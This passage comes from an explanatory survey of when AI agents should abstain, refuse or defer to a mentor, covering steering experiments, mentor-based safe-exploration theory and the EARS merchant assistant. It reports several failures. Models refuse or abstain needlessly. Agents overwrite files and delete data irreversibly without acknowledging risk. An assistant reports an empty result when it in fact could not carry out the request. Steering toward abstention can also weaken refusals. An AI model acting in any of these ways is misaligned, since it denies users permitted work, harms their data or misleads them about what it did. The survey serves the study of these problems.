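Adding a random direction of the same size raised the rate in the first row to 13 per cent at most, so disturbing the model is not enough to produce the effect. The last row is evidence against the direction specifically representing "I can't know this". Llama 3.1 normally answers "Hey man, what's up?" with a friendly remark, but with the direction added, it replies that there is no prior conversation or context. Lim and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent a broader tendency to withhold a response.

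Some of the induced abstentions were also errors. When the altered Llama model was asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, its response was that there was no record of such a person, but the correct answer is Cleopatra. The automated judge counted rejections of a question's premise as abstentions, whether or not the premise was false. When the researchers added the direction to Qwen3.5, 60 per cent of its responses to answerable questions both abstained and gave an answer, usually by rejecting the premise, and only 28 per cent abstained without answering.

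Lim and colleagues computed a separate direction for refusal from harmful and harmless prompts. Its similarity to the abstention direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68. Adding the refusal direction when Llama was asked the Cleopatra question made it say that it couldn't provide information on that, without mentioning missing evidence. But changes meant to affect only abstention can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so developers who alter either behaviour should test the other.

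### A pessimist with a mentor

Neither abstaining nor refusing gets the disk cleared. Some agents can also hand control to someone else, and the theory of such agents covers when and how often they should do so.

Cohen and Hutter designed an idealized agent with a mentor, who can be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent keeps a list of possible world-models and updates their probabilities by Bayes's rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share $\beta$ of the total probability, say 95 per cent, and finds the plan with the best worst-case value among them. It then draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. The agent defers to the mentor if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if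 its own worst-case value is zero.

The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are both on the agent's lists, and that real rewards never fall below some positive number. Under these assumptions, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Suppose a program could recognize the deletion of a customer database from the history within the time limits that define the agent's list of models. The list then contains a twin of the true world that is identical until a customer database is deleted, after which all rewards are zero. The twin and the true world make the same predictions until the deletion, so no earlier evidence can favour one over the other. In the perilous environment discussed earlier, by contrast, each survival made the dangerous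 hypothesis less credible than its safe twin. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the twin of the true world in the set, deleting a database has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers.

The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time on its own is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the true world's prior probability and $c$ is the twin's prior as a fraction of it. If $w$ is 1 per cent and $c$ is one in a thousand, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 99.99999 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise $w$. The designers don't have to describe or even think of the event, which is the main attraction. But the protection ends when the mentor deletes one customer database and rewards continue, because that refutes the twin.

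The agent can do better than its mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin between two actions, one giving a reward of 1 and the other ½, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. Its main drawbacks are that computing its beliefs is intractable in general and that the proof doesn't bound the number of questions it asks. Even if the probability of asking goes to zero, it can do so slowly enough that the total number of questions grows forever.

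*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) does give rates for a successor design. Real rewards in this design lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible to receive $-L$, a large loss that never occurs. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. If $L$ is 99, for example, an untried plan that would raise its reward from 0.9 to 1 is worth trying only if the chance of permanent disaster is below 0.1 per cent. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or lower, and at random times, so that it can learn from what the mentor does.

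They prove that, for any fixed margin, the share of steps on which the agent falls short of its best mentor by more than that margin tends to zero, and that no simple event happens for the first time while the agent is in control. The random handovers can still take up much of the mentor's time. A handover starts at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, a mentor would still be in charge about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps, and about 4 per cent after a trillion.

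The agent's hypotheses are semimeasures, so Ebtekar and Cohen also had to choose a value for rewards that never arrive. They use 0, and expect that normalizing, or using any other value between $-L$ and 1, would give the same results. The choice probably matters little because the agent's caution comes from the imagined loss. In an alternative version, the modelled rewards stay between 0 and 1 and every undefined reward counts as $-L$, so the caution comes from the missing probability instead.

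### How many questions are enough

Learners need some outside help or a strong assumption. If one untried action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no learner can do better than guess.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that having a mentor isn't enough either. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner's goal is to survive every round. They prove that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor for help goes to zero, then in the worst case catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

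The proof uses many separate situations where a mistake is rarely catastrophic. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and in each section one of two actions is safe. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict it in another. The wrong action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average. A learner that asks 100 questions learns the safe action in at most 100 sections, so it has to guess in nearly all of the 10,000 and is wrong about half the time. Over a million rounds, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about four in a million.

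The result changes under two conditions. Advice must carry over between similar cases, so that using the mentor's action from a nearby input adds a risk at most proportional to the distance. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. The learner can then follow a standard learning algorithm and ask the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every earlier question whose answer supports the proposed action. As the number of rounds grows, the learner's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero.

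Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world that never resets. The number of questions over $T$ rounds grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. Leaving constants aside, this is about 3 per cent of a million rounds if $n$ is 1, but 53 per cent if $n$ is 10. To bring the share down to 1 per cent with ten dimensions, the agent would need $10^{44}$ rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large, and suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples.

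They also assume that the agent measures distances between inputs perfectly, which amounts to assuming a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Every detector tested on the unfamiliar photographs that researchers found inside ImageNet missed at least 64 per cent of them. An agent with such a detector would often act without asking in the cases where the proof requires it to ask.

### Whether agents report that they are blocked

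Deferring works only if the reasoner explains what is wrong when it asks for help. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in an assistant for merchants on a large e-commerce platform, where a coordinating model passes requests to smaller specialized models. The system can't filter customers by age or gender. When a merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50, the original specialist still searched for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old", and the assistant reported that there were none. The merchant couldn't tell this answer from a correct report of an empty list.

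The researchers trained each specialist to return a reason whenever it couldn't carry out a request because the request was ambiguous, lacked information, needed a function the specialist didn't have, or belonged with another specialist. The coordinator could then ask the merchant a question, offer an alternative or send the request elsewhere. Four language models labelled the training examples, and an example counted as a case for abstention only if all four agreed on the reason.

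The share of requests handled correctly rose from 68.5 to 78.9 per cent. Describing the four reasons in the prompt raised it only to 70.5 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from the specialist that selects groups of customers, where the right response to about 24 per cent of requests was to abstain. The specialist for sales figures stayed at 75 per cent, and abstaining was right for fewer than 2 per cent of its requests. In a comparison on 2,000 real requests, human experts judged 84 per cent of the new system's sessions successful, up from 71.5 per cent.

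The experts judged 93 per cent of the abstentions correct, but the specialists abstained in only 70 per cent of the cases where they should have. If 200 of every 1,000 requests called for abstention, the specialists would correctly decline 140, miss 60 and needlessly decline about 11 others. Xie and colleagues therefore reduced silent failure without eliminating it, with fairly few unnecessary abstentions.

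Agents can also fail to mention danger. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents took 97 per cent of their unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk. These actions were most commonly overwriting files and deleting data, and three quarters of them were irreversible. Noticing a mistake also did little to help an agent recover from it. In software engineering, agents recovered from 76 per cent of first mistakes whether or not they had noticed them. In general computer use, they recovered from 18 per cent of the first mistakes they noticed and 16 per cent of those they didn't. This favours telling someone else about a problem over leaving the agent to repair it alone.

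### The price of caution

An agent that reports every doubt would be exhausting to work with. In the disk example, with $v$ at −100, asking is better than deleting only if the chance of unfamiliar contents is above about 3 per cent. Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. If the engineer gets so many questions that they catch only half of the dangerous cases instead of nine tenths, the advantage of asking over deleting falls from 6.9 points to 2.5. If they approve everything without looking, asking is 3 points worse than deleting.

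Refusals can be needless too, as when a model declines to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because the request contains the word "kill". Needless abstention already occurs in ordinary use. In experiments by Lim and colleagues, the unaltered models abstained on 8 to 14 per cent of 50 conversational openings, none of which gave any reason to abstain. These rates are rough, because they represent only four to seven cases per model and the automated judge makes some mistakes. Training can make the problem much worse. The model that Liang and colleagues trained wrongly abstained on a fifth of answerable questions.

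The loss from caution is easy to overlook because an agent that abstains never sees what it missed. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, analyse an agent that has no mentor and can either act or abstain for a guaranteed reward of 0. The reward for acting is at most 1 but has no lower limit. They show that caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. If familiar inputs turn up often enough, the agent can learn safely by at first acting only on inputs close to them.

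If every input is far from anything familiar, no method works well. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and acting either always gains 1 point or always loses 999. An agent that acts once could lose 999 points, while one that never acts could miss out on 1,000. The agent can't learn which is true by abstaining. Liaw and Plaut recommend abstaining every time in such a case, which is sensible if abstaining is harmless, as they assume. But a car that doesn't recognize what is ahead can't always stop safely, for example when it is on a railway crossing.

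Often a better remedy is an action that can be undone. Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people do from a serious but not fatal case of food poisoning. The disk agent could move the folder to another drive instead of deleting it. If the contents turned out to matter, someone could move them back within minutes, and the loss would be perhaps 1 point instead of 1,000. This would let the agent act at once without knowing what the folder contains.
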